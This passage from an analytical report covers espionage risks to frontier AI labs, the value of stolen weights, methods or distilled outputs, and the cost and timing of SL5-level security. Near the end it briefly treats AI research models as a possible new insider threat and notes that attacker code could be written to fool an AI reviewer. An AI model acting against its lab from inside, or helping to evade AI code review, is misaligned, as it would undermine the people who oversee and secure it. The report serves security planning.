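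**Applicants with false identities.** In the passage Constantin quotes, Anthropic's filing mentions only "individuals seeking employment under false identities". That wording fits trained spies, ordinary fraudsters and North Korean IT workers equally well. North Korea has sent large numbers of these workers into remote jobs at Western companies under stolen or invented identities, mainly to earn money for the state. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that some were using Claude to get and keep those jobs. Such a worker would have access to secrets if hired, but might have no instructions to steal any.

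Nvidia makes the chips that most AI companies depend on, but is not usually counted as a frontier lab. It removed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, after reports of extramarital affairs, and later reinstated him. One reported affair was with Alice Huang, an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. US officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency, and they are investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025.

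At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang admitted for the first time that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia's chips to China. That concerns hardware, as do most of the questions in *What we know about the mystery woman* (Scribner, 2026) and *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (PBS News, 2026). Huang also told Congress that he does not believe he gave the woman sensitive data (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). He could be honest and still be wrong, because people can reveal secrets through elicitation without realizing it. But "contact with" an intelligence agency can mean anything from working for it to having once met one of its officers, and nobody has shown publicly that the relationship was an operation.

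**The surveillance of Palantir staff.** The case with the firmest official claim of state direction apparently wasn't about stealing AI. In November a grand jury indicted Igor D'iu, a Russian, for acting as an unregistered agent and stalking employees of Palantir, a defence and software company. An FBI official said the Russian government had "recruited, directed, and funded" him (Martin, *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*, 2026). The indictment describes electronic surveillance, files on employees and their families, and a pursuit of one woman for nearly 30 miles. A US prosecutor said the motive was Palantir's help for Ukraine (The Moscow Times, *U.S. Indicts Russian National for Stalking Palantir Employees as ‘Foreign Agent’*, 2026).

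D'iu also allegedly photographed laptop screens at cafés near the company's offices in Palo Alto. RAND warned about this kind of exposure when people work outside the office, and specifically listed reading over someone's shoulder. An AI researcher who reads a training memo in a café takes the same risk. If the charges are true, they also show that a state will send someone thousands of miles to follow ordinary employees of an American technology company, and that this person need not be a trained officer, since Russia recruited D'iu through the messaging app Telegram.

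### Why the lack of a confirmed theft proves little

No government or frontier lab appears to have publicly confirmed that a state stole a leading model's weights or the core methods behind one. Gladstone's anonymous insiders said states regularly stole weights, but they gave no case that others could check. Attempts are better documented. In October 2024, for example, OpenAI reported that a group it suspected of being based in China had sent malicious emails to its employees, and said its defences had blocked them.

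Bhutia's *Espionage Comes For AI* suggests that the device found behind a television at OpenAI may be the first confirmed case of spying inside an AI company. That is true only if Google doesn't count as an AI company, since a jury had convicted Ding in the Google case nine months earlier. The device confirms that somebody was spying, but not that a state was involved.

A successful theft might stay unknown for several reasons. Stealing an idea doesn't remove it from its owner, so nothing goes missing. A rival that later uses the same method can claim to have invented it independently, and often that will be true. Labs also have a reason to keep quiet, since disclosure could worry customers and investors. OpenAI told neither the public nor the FBI about its 2023 breach. Governments keep quiet too. The United States never prosecuted the Manhattan Project spy Theodore Hall, partly because a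 trial would have revealed that it had decoded Soviet messages.

The silence is reassuring only to the extent that thefts would become public. If someone starts with a 50 per cent estimate that a state has stolen a lab's core methods, and the public would hear about one such theft in ten, hearing nothing should lower the estimate to about 47 per cent. If the public would hear about eight in ten, it should fall to about 17 per cent. For ideas, one in ten seems more realistic. The chance of discovery is probably somewhat higher for weights, because a thief has to move a very large file.

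The known cases are also a poor guide to what a skilled intelligence service would do. Ding stored stolen files with the company he was stealing from, and whoever bugged OpenAI left the recorder where staff found it in two days. People who make such mistakes get caught, so most publicly known cases involve them. RAND's experts expected more skill from OC4 and OC5, but we can't tell from these cases whether they were right.

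### Suspicion by nationality

The three people charged in these cases come from China, Saudi Arabia and Russia, but if labs responded by watching their foreign staff, they would be watching a large share of the field. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated that 38 per cent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States.

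From November 2018 to February 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative to stop Chinese economic espionage. MIT Technology Review examined the initiative's cases in 2021 and found that nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage and that only about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted. Many of the cases against academics concerned undisclosed ties to China and involved no stolen secrets. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, a year after his arrest.

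The share of Chinese defendants doesn't prove bias by itself, since the programme was about China. The official who closed it said he had found no prosecution that rested on prejudice, though he accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias. A 2018 study by the lawyer Andrew Kim is stronger evidence of bias. It found that in economic espionage cases from 1996 to 2015, about 21 per cent of defendants with Chinese names were never proved guilty of spying or another serious crime, compared with 11 per cent of those with Western names. This suggests that investigators needed less evidence to charge people of Chinese origin.

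Security officers have reason to consider foreign ties. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia have all put pressure on people abroad through relatives at home, so an employee with parents in Shanghai may be easier to coerce than one with parents in Ohio. But being vulnerable to threats doesn't make an employee disloyal, and one who expects suspicion is less likely to report a threat. Nationality is also a poor way to find spies. A hypothetical lab has 1,000 researchers, 400 of them born in China, and Beijing has recruited two of the 400 and one of the other 600. An investigator who looked only at the 400 would put 398 innocent people under suspicion and miss one of the three spies. Snowden and Martin, the contractors who took NSA secrets, were American, and so was Abouammo.

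Most of RAND's measures avoid this problem because they apply to everyone. A compartment limits what any employee can take, and a log records who opened a file regardless of where they were born. But at ISL4, rules on travel and relationships weigh much more on people with family abroad. At ISL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would limit the most sensitive insights to staff cleared by a single country, with no routine sharing with foreign nationals. A lab could not easily impose that limit alone, because US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, or to prefer citizens over permanent residents, unless a law or a government contract requires it.

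Excluding people can also give a rival the knowledge that the exclusion was meant to protect. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the US government accused him of being a communist and revoked his clearance. It kept him under partial house arrest for five years, then let him leave for China, where he led its missile programme.

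## What a thief would gain from weights, algorithms or copied outputs

A state that wants to catch up with an American lab could steal the lab's model weights or the methods behind them. Without any spying, its companies could also train their own models on answers from the lab's public service, a practice called distillation. Which of these is most valuable depends on what the rival already has.

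| What the rival takes | What it gains | What else it needs | How the advantage ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | One working model, without the filters that customers face | The architecture, and computers to run the model | The lab's newer models overtake it |
| Algorithmic insights | An improvement to every model it builds later | Chips, data and skilled staff | Others publish the method, find it themselves or replace it |
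| Outputs | Some abilities of a model on sale | A decent model of its own, and computers to train it | The lab cuts off access, or releases something better |

### One model now or better models later

A thief can use stolen weights immediately and train them further for other purposes, but other models soon match their performance. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. Other models may catch up sooner in some skills. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said in April 2026 that openly published models would match the leading ones at finding software flaws in "something like six months" (Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*).

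Six months of superior hacking can still be valuable, because a state would keep whatever it took after the model became ordinary.

Stolen insights take longer to become useful, but they stay useful over several generations of models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this a "generative advantage" and think it makes some insights more valuable than any single model. Even a thief without the chips or staff to use an insight could cause the lab a serious loss by selling it to someone who has them.

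### What 18 months of secret progress is worth

The usual measure of an insight's value is how much computing power it saves. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, uses more than 200 evaluations of language models to estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed about every eight months. At that rate, *m* months of progress reduce the computing power needed by a factor of 2 to the power *m*/8, which is about 2.8 for 12 months and 4.8 for 18.

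Suppose a lab has kept 18 months of algorithmic progress to itself, and a rival with a fifth of its computing power steals all of it. The stolen methods would make the rival's computing power 4.8 times as effective, enough to nearly match what the lab could have built with its old methods. But the lab would still have the new methods too, so the theft would cut its lead in effective computing power from a factor of 24 (5 times 4.8) to a factor of 5.

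Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Better methods multiply that by 2.8, for a total of about 14-fold a year. At this pace, a 24-fold lead equals about 14 months of progress and a fivefold lead about seven, so the theft would halve the rival's delay. The rival would then stay about seven months behind, as long as it added computers and new methods as fast as the lab did.

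If the rival had instead stolen the weights of the lab's best model, it would have closed the 14-month gap immediately, but only for that model. After 14 months its own research would have produced something as good, and by then it would be as far behind the lab as before. A rival in a hurry should therefore prefer the weights, while one that expects a long contest and has plenty of chips should prefer the methods.

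The calculation for insights rests on three generous assumptions. The first is that the rival knew none of the methods already. If its own researchers had made half the progress, only nine months' worth would be left to steal, and the theft would be worth a factor of 2.2. The second is that the rival can use everything it takes, although some methods will depend on the lab's chips, software or data. The third is that nobody publishes the methods in the meantime.

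### How fast methods improve

The eight-month figure is uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 14 months, and their data end in 2023. Newer estimates are mostly higher, but they measure different things.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) takes the fall in the price of using openly published models and removes the part due to cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale of ability, then looks at the models that make the best use of their training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considers how quickly the computing needed to reach an existing level of ability falls, which is the closest of the three to the position of a rival trying to catch up. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviews the estimates, including his own from 2024, and gives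 a best guess that covers all training.

At the other extreme, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses experiments at MIT to derive a figure that counts only improvements helping small and large models equally.

| Estimate | Gain in 12 months | Gain in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, improvements that work at any scale | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.8 (1.8 to 5.3) | 4.8 (2.4 to 12) |
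| *The Price of Progress* | About 3 | About 5 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | About 9 (3 to 40) | About 27 (5 to 250) |
| Epoch AI, best guess | About 10 (2 to 50) | About 32 (3 to 350) |
| MIRI, catching up | 16 to 60 | 64 to 460 |

The 18-month column assumes each rate stays constant. At the top row's rate, the theft would be nearly worthless, while at the bottom row's rate it would be worth more than most countries' entire stock of AI chips. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and accepts that one criticism of his 2024 study, if correct, could mean the true rate is as much as nine times slower. He defends only the broader conclusion that methods improve several-fold each year.

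Even a correct rate may not describe what a spy could steal. Ho suspects that much of the measured gain comes from better training data. A thief can fairly easily steal a recipe for cleaning data, but the cleaned data may run to many terabytes, and the lab may have paid experts a great deal to write some of it.

Much of the rest may depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without various innovations. Most of the innovations helped only a little, and together they cut the computing needed by less than a factor of ten. The main exception was the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, which helped more in larger training runs. According to Ho's account, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in a very small run and 26 times as efficient in one with 30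 times the computing.

If a secret method depended on scale that strongly, a thief with a fifth of the lab's computing power would get roughly half the benefit or less. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of computing power more than smaller ones. However, their experiments used tiny models, so they had to extrapolate a long way to full-size ones. They also left out most gains from better data and from training after the main run.

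A study of finished models supports part of this. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. At the frontier, computing power explained 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance. Among smaller models, some developers needed up to 61 times as much computing power as others to get the same result.

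So a thief short of chips could use stolen methods to build good small models, but would probably still struggle to build the best large one. Part of the "secret sauce" might not be algorithms, since Mertens and colleagues include in it high-quality data and the use of stronger models as teachers. Their data end just as labs began spending heavily on training models to reason at length, where methods may matter more.

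AI that does AI research could change these values. METR (2026) finds many credible claims that AI has begun to speed up algorithmic progress, but can't tell by how much. If AI doubled the rate of progress, 12 months of secret work would be worth a factor of 8 instead of 2.8.

The distinction between weights and insights would also start to blur, because stolen weights could produce new insights, though they would need computers to run on. In Tadepalli's model, AI research speeds itself up indefinitely only if AI can do a growing share of the work and its running costs fall quickly enough. Without that fall in costs, a fixed stock of chips supports a fixed number of automated researchers, however able they are. Running costs were the tighter limit in 80 per cent of the simulations. A thief who took an automated researcher might therefore want the lab's methods for running it cheaply almost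 as much as the weights.

### Copying through ordinary access

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The developer never sees the stronger model's weights or training methods, and learns only what the answers reveal about the subjects it asks about. Distillation can still save a great deal of computing. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the model it imitated, for 3 per cent of the computing used to train that model.

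On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation of American models. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies allegedly got round regional bans through resellers, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and tried to extract the models' step-by-step reasoning as well as their answers.

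The agencies say this copying is the core of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". They add that it happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered it.

The advisory is specific about what the companies took. For example, it says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot list American models and the skills copied from them, but do not explain how anyone traced the accounts to the companies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations earlier in the year. Those accusations give the advisory some support, but the agencies may have relied on OpenAI's and Anthropic's records.

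The dates in the DeepSeek entry also conflict. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, which came out in December 2024 and January 2025. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek later updated both its models, which could explain some of the mismatch, but Sonnet 4.5 was released after the period the agencies give. Moonshot's list includes a model whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These problems don't refute the main allegation, but they suggest that the lists were compiled carelessly.

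The claim that distillation is the "core" of Chinese AI is the hardest to accept on this evidence. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion copied tokens would be less than 0.1% of its training data. A small number of excellent worked answers can matter far more than their share of the data, especially late in training, but the companies also needed capable models of their own to train on those answers.

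The agencies have a stronger case when they call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, although DeepSeek had disclosed that the figure excluded earlier research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put DeepSeek's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

China rejected the accusations the next day. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", and the ministry urged Washington not to make "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused the United States of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li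 (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

The commerce ministry is right that distillation is common, and the agencies themselves call it legitimate and useful. They object to copying without permission, through accounts meant to hide who was querying the model. In their quoted replies, the ministries do not address that objection.

### Whether easy copying makes spying pointless

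Distillation is very cheap compared with espionage. In 2025 Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for its mid-priced Sonnet models, so 10 billion tokens would cost $150,000. RAND allows $10 million for a standard operation by a leading state. Distillation also doesn't require anyone to recruit an engineer or risk arrest. If Chinese companies can stay within a year of the frontier through distillation and their own research, the case for a billion-dollar theft looks weaker.

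But a group that copies a model's outputs can query only the models a lab sells access to. It has to wait for each release, and the lab's filters may still block the most dangerous subjects. A thief with the weights has none of these limits. It could even train another model on the stolen model's answers, generating as many as its computers could handle.

Distillation and espionage are therefore only partly substitutes. Copying reduces the value of stealing a released model, so it should push spies towards unreleased ones. But if the labs' defences against copying cut Chinese companies off from released models, stealing those models would become more attractive.

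Labs also keep some of their models' discoveries secret. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

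These findings could be more useful to an intelligence service than either company's weights. If they led to a practical attack, a state could read current messages, forge identities and, depending on the type of weakness, decrypt traffic it had recorded years earlier. It could not get the findings through distillation, because the models that found the weaknesses are not on sale. The companies are also adding safeguards to public and internal models to prevent their use in attacks on cryptography, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* (2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that the companies are restricting access to the research as well.

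A lab could follow both of RAND's scales closely and still overlook a mathematical weakness. The weakness is not a set of weights, and because it does not improve an AI system, it does not meet RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight. But it is as hard to guard as an insight, since the main idea may be short enough to remember and could also be in the model's saved output.

Its value will also fall over time as organisations move to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Other organisations will probably take longer, so a thief who acted soon would have the most targets. Rival states already know from the announcement that there is something to find.

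### If rivals would find it anyway

"American labs are not the only research labs," the two companies wrote in their statement. Two labs found weaknesses in the same few months, though the companies don't say whether they were the same weaknesses. If a Chinese lab is close behind, a theft would save Beijing only the time its own researchers would need to reach the same result.

The same reasoning applies to training methods and considerably lowers their value. At the eight-month rate, a full set of methods that the rival would have found itself in four months is worth a factor of only 1.4. Many ideas spread quickly, as reasoning models did, because researchers change jobs, publish papers and notice what rivals' products can do.

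Still, some secrets last. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how cheaper systems catch up with the frontier, assumes that developers share progress, but acknowledges that this is a simplification. Leading companies may keep some innovations from spreading, which could slow the catching up considerably. This fits the lasting differences that Mertens and colleagues found between developers, at least for smaller models. A thief can also learn which experiments failed. Rivals rarely publish this information, and it may save months of expensive training runs.

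A further objection is that some of these secrets ought to be shared. Google published the transformer in 2017, and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the main idea behind reinforcement learning from human feedback the same year. Both helped rivals but also gave universities, small companies and safety researchers tools they would otherwise have lacked. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a method that improves medical reasoning, which could do more good if many organizations had it than if one company kept it secret. They take no position on which insights labs should share and call the question highly contested.

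The argument for openness is weakest where efficiency creates the danger. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers governments that try to control dangerous AI by monitoring large computing clusters. As training becomes more efficient, the same model needs less computing, until someone can train it on a cluster too small to monitor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worry most about techniques that are applied after training and need little computing, because a small team could use them to strengthen a model it had downloaded for free.

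A lab with a new method often can't tell which kind it has. It can keep the method secret and publish it later, but it can't withdraw it once it is public. Labs therefore have reason to be cautious with new methods, but not to guard all of them as if a foreign state wanted every one.

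## What state-proof security would cost, and how long it would take

Protecting even a few methods against a top-priority state operation would be expensive. A lab would need shielded buildings, secure chips and trained investigators, and would have to pay for them years before using them. Once the strict security rules applied, it would also lose research time every day. Published estimates of construction costs are rough, and nobody seems to have measured the lost research.

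### Where the cost comes from

AI researchers rely on software that other people write and constantly update, and an air gap cuts them off from it. RAND thought in 2024 that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict security review because they depend on so many other programs. A lab would have to do a lot of work to secure these platforms or write its own.

Repairs also take longer at SL5, because nobody may connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to diagnose a critical fault. If a training cluster costs $10 billion and lasts five years, each idle day wastes about $5.5 million, so three extra days of repairs waste more than $16 million. Lost computing time also makes it harder to decide how to contain an intruder, according to *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a review of existing standards by the think tank FAI.

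Compartments make it harder to combine ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call ISL5's ban on working in more than one top compartment particularly challenging in AI, because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. If ten teams in separate compartments each had one secret idea, there would be 45 possible pairs of ideas, and no researcher would know both ideas in any pair. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force behind the draft SL5 standard, said in her May 2025 talk *Security* that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs".

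She also thought US clearances were too slow for the industry, and that labs could not replace the many non-citizens in critical technical jobs. Her only figure was an informal guess about where one company's staff seemed to come from, not their citizenship, so it doesn't show how many people a citizenship rule would exclude. The draft standard has no citizenship rule, but some good researchers would still fail its private vetting or refuse to go through it. Staff with the most access would have to repeat the vetting every 13 months.

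Secure buildings need specialised construction and then accreditation, and secure chips must be planned even further ahead. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a lab can't gain influence over a chip maker's plans retroactively. Companies are building ordinary data centres at an unprecedented rate. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, says these are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers, and that security is simpler and cheaper to include from the start than to add later. Each ordinary data centre that a lab may later want to convert therefore adds to the eventual cost.

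The draft standard could also change how labs train models. It confines each weight enclave to one building, and any transfer too large for the enclave's outgoing data cap has to travel on encrypted drives. Sites that train one model together normally need to exchange updates frequently, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may become infeasible. As a speculative alternative, they suggest synchronising the sites once a day by carrying drives between them.

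Serving customers is the hardest problem, because the weights have to be on machines that answer requests from the internet. RAND proposed tamper-proof hardware for this, but the hardware did not exist in 2024, and RAND left open basic questions such as how a lab would copy a model onto more devices when demand rose. Thiergart asked in her talk whether a lab could run models for customers at SL5 at all. If it couldn't, it would have to sell a weaker model and give up the income from its best one.

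### One researcher's day

To find out why her lab's newest model sometimes invents references, a researcher has to examine the numbers inside the model while it answers.

At SL2 she works from home on a company laptop and logs in with a hardware key. The weights stay on the company's servers, but she can run almost any code on them. In the morning she downloads a free analysis tool released the night before. Her first result looks strange, so she posts a graph in the company chat, and a colleague who prepares training data recognises the likely cause. An AI assistant rewrites her code, and by evening she has tried four ideas. The security rules have hardly slowed her down, though she may not use the laptop for personal business or connect over unprotected Wi-Fi.

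At SL5, with the matching rules for algorithmic insights, a researcher has to work in a secure building. She leaves her phone outside, goes through a pair of interlocking doors, and can't start until a second authorised person is there. If she needs a new analysis tool, software has to screen it in a separate staging area before she can use it, and a person may have to examine anything suspicious.

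Her code needs direct access to the weights, so it has to run inside an enclave, where the draft bans interactive coding. She can't run a line, look at the result and change it, but has to submit a finished program for testing and signing. Suppose that takes until the next morning, so she can try one idea a day. If the result looks strange, she can't show it to the colleague who would recognise the cause, because he works in another compartment. She has to send him a question through the security staff. She can still use an AI assistant that runs inside the network, but she can't continue working at home.

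With these invented figures, a project that needs 40 attempts takes 10 working days at SL2 and 40 at SL5. Priya would probably adapt by submitting several versions of her program at once. Many of her colleagues would also lose less time, because the draft lets them run unreviewed code in confined parts of the isolated network, away from the enclaves.

The effect on the whole lab therefore depends on how much of its work needs direct access to the weights. If a tenth of the work took four times as long and the rest stayed the same, the lab would need 30 per cent more time overall. If the same slowdown affected just under 4 per cent of the work, output would fall by about 10 per cent, the figure Aschenbrenner used in his argument for strict security. Both calculations understate the slowdown under SL5, because everyone on an isolated network loses internet access and everyone in a compartment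 loses access to some colleagues.

Safety research could suffer more than most research, because much of it consists of probing the newest model's behavior. Some of this harm would come well before SL5. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives full access to the weights, and it wants to stop such access at SL3. At that level, it would let at most 100 people run arbitrary code on the weights with limited output, and at most 50 have direct access on an isolated network.

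### The published estimates

RAND's Sella Nevo seems to have published the only cost figure for SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay published by the think tank IFP, Nevo writes that full-scale SL5 data centres would take "tens of billions in funding". The essay calls on the White House to coordinate the wider effort over two to three years.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Time or money | Basis |
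|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Developing and deploying the measures needed against the most capable attackers | "e.g., five years" | An example in a report based on expert interviews |
| *Security*, 2025 | Giving US labs the option of SL5 | Three years, ideally less | The task force's goal |
| Nevo, 2025 | A government-led push towards SL5 | Two to three years | A proposal |
| Nevo, 2025 | Building full-scale SL5 data centres | Tens of billions of dollars | No calculation given |
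| Thiergart and colleagues, 2026 | Giving labs the option of SL5 | 2028 or 2029, plus up to six months to switch it on | The task force's goal |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, 2026 | Isolated, accredited buildings for ISL5 | "Years" | Expert workshop and interviews |

Most of these dates are goals or proposals, and none comes from someone who has built an SL5 system for frontier AI. They also aren't directly comparable, because the task force wants labs to be able to switch SL5 on, whereas RAND's five years includes deploying the measures. RAND thought SL5 would probably need government help, so the timing depends partly on decisions labs don't control.

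Nevo's figure is not a good basis for a budget because it doesn't show how much the security would add to the cost of an ordinary data centre. It is unclear how many data centres the figure covers, or whether it includes the chips and power supply that a lab would have to buy anyway.

Even so, the sum is affordable by the industry's standards. IAPS reports that data centre companies are planning to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If SL5 facilities cost $30 billion over three years, the $10 billion a year would be about 3 per cent of an annual investment of $300 billion. Security staff would cost much less. RAND calls for a team of about 100 people at SL4, which would cost $100 million a year at $1 million each. The lost research would probably hurt a lab more than the spending, but no one has published an estimate of it. A lab could measure the loss by giving the same project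 to two teams and making one of them follow the SL5 rules.

### What RAND's experts disagreed about

The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed about shielding and secure rooms. Those from the intelligence community mostly thought these were essential, while some from traditional cybersecurity were doubtful. The report doesn't include the number of experts on each side, so the split may reflect the views of a few individuals.

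Both sides could be right about different years. Shielding adds little security until a lab has closed the easier routes into its network, but if a building will need shielding in 2029, its plans have to include it now.

The experts also argued about measures that would damage a lab's productivity, collaboration and culture. Both sides generally accepted that security was necessary and that strong security would be very expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefit to a particular organisation would justify the disruption. A better cost estimate would not settle the argument on its own. A lab would also have to decide how much its insights are worth and which attackers it expects, and RAND deliberately makes neither judgement.

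The argument is mainly about the top two levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think even ISL3 is within the range of what security-conscious defence contractors already do, but they describe ISL4 and ISL5 as "a fundamentally different mode of operation".

### Whether the defences would be ready in time

The draft standard is mainly meant for the moment when labs automate their research, but some forecasters now expect that moment to come before SL5 is ready. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress substantially. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

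The forecasters, at the AI Futures Project, changed their minds mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

If the task force meets its goal and a lab then takes the full six months to switch over, SL5 would be in place between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A lab that automated its research in 2027 would be without it for six months to three and a half years. If the work took five years from now, as in RAND's example, SL5 would not be ready until late 2031.

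These forecasts can change quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Lifland and colleagues published their November update in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) says many people remain sceptical of such short timelines, and also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

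Even if the forecast is wrong by a year or two, labs would have little time to spare. Construction delays matter more when AI progress is faster. If AI improves at twice its historical rate, a building that takes three years to finish will open after six years' worth of ordinary progress.

Automation could reduce the daily burden of SL5, though. AI systems that do research don't need to carry phones or leave the secure building, and the draft standard already includes a place for them to run experiments inside the isolated network. A lab that relied on them could also give far fewer people access to its weights and methods. But Thiergart argues that labs must then treat the models as a new kind of insider threat, so they would need controls that governments have never had to design for human staff.

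### Protecting less, but sooner

A lab could start by securing only its most dangerous models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes stronger protection for internal models that pose more risk than the best model on public sale. At a minimum, that protection should be able to stop OC4 attackers. Besides unreleased models, the protected group could include copies without safety training and versions that researchers have deliberately taught to misbehave. To find them, the lab would need a complete list of its internal models and a way to decide which ones to test.

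This is promising because an unreleased model doesn't have to send answers to millions of customers, so the lab can limit its outgoing data much more tightly. A smaller group of staff would also run into the problems with the new rules before everyone else had to follow them.

But strictly protecting one copy of a model achieves little if the same weights are stored elsewhere with weaker protection. Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 and public Fable 5 share their weights, for example, so a thief could take either. Labs also save checkpoints, which are copies of a model at various stages of training, and FAI points out that these are portable. They would need the same protection, starting before the lab knew how capable the finished model would be. Nevo proposes small secure sites that could run finished models but not train them. In an emergency, a lab could move a model there if it turned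 out to be dangerous after training, though a spy might already have copied it.

Separating research systems from those that serve customers would keep experimental models off public systems, so a flaw in a customer product would be less likely to expose them. It would protect a model's weights only until release, when the developer would have to copy them to the machines that serve customers. Those copies would still be worth stealing if other developers needed several more months to match the model. The separation could protect training methods for longer, because serving customers requires only the finished model.

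The research side would still need data from outside, and limits on outgoing data don't stop an attacker from hiding something harmful in incoming data.

AI could make the software part of SL5 faster and cheaper. Nevo notes that a leading company's code can run to billions of lines, too much for people to inspect closely. A Pentagon research programme is already working on translating C code automatically into Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. Nevo wants the government to build on this work and to fund formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software behaves as intended. AI could also help labs check or replace outside programs that would otherwise fail a strict review.

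However, attackers can use a new tool immediately, while defenders often have to evaluate it and get approval first. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker could write code designed to fool an AI reviewer, so a lab could not rely on AI review alone. AI also can't do much to speed up the slowest work, such as constructing a shielded building or manufacturing new chips.

Nevo wants to prepare for SL5 without requiring labs to work under it yet. The country would pay for the buildings and technology now, but accept slower research only if AI became important enough to national security. This avoids most of the cost on which RAND's experts disagreed. But a lab that had never worked under the rules would discover many of the rules' problems during the six months it spent switching over, when foreign states might be trying hardest to break in.

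## Policies that could close the gap

Shielded buildings and secure chips take years to prepare, and a lab that pays for them risks falling behind rivals that don't. A government can order every lab to have them, help pay for them, or offer services that only a state can provide. The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025) looked at how the United States had improved security in other industries and rated four options for AI.

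### Four ways to make labs spend more on security

Mitch and colleagues say they studied seven American security regimes, but their tables list eight in total. The regimes cover nuclear plants, chemical plants, the electricity grid, health records, card payments, cloud services for federal agencies, and classified and sensitive information held by contractors. In early 2025, they also interviewed 17 people, few of whom worked at AI labs.

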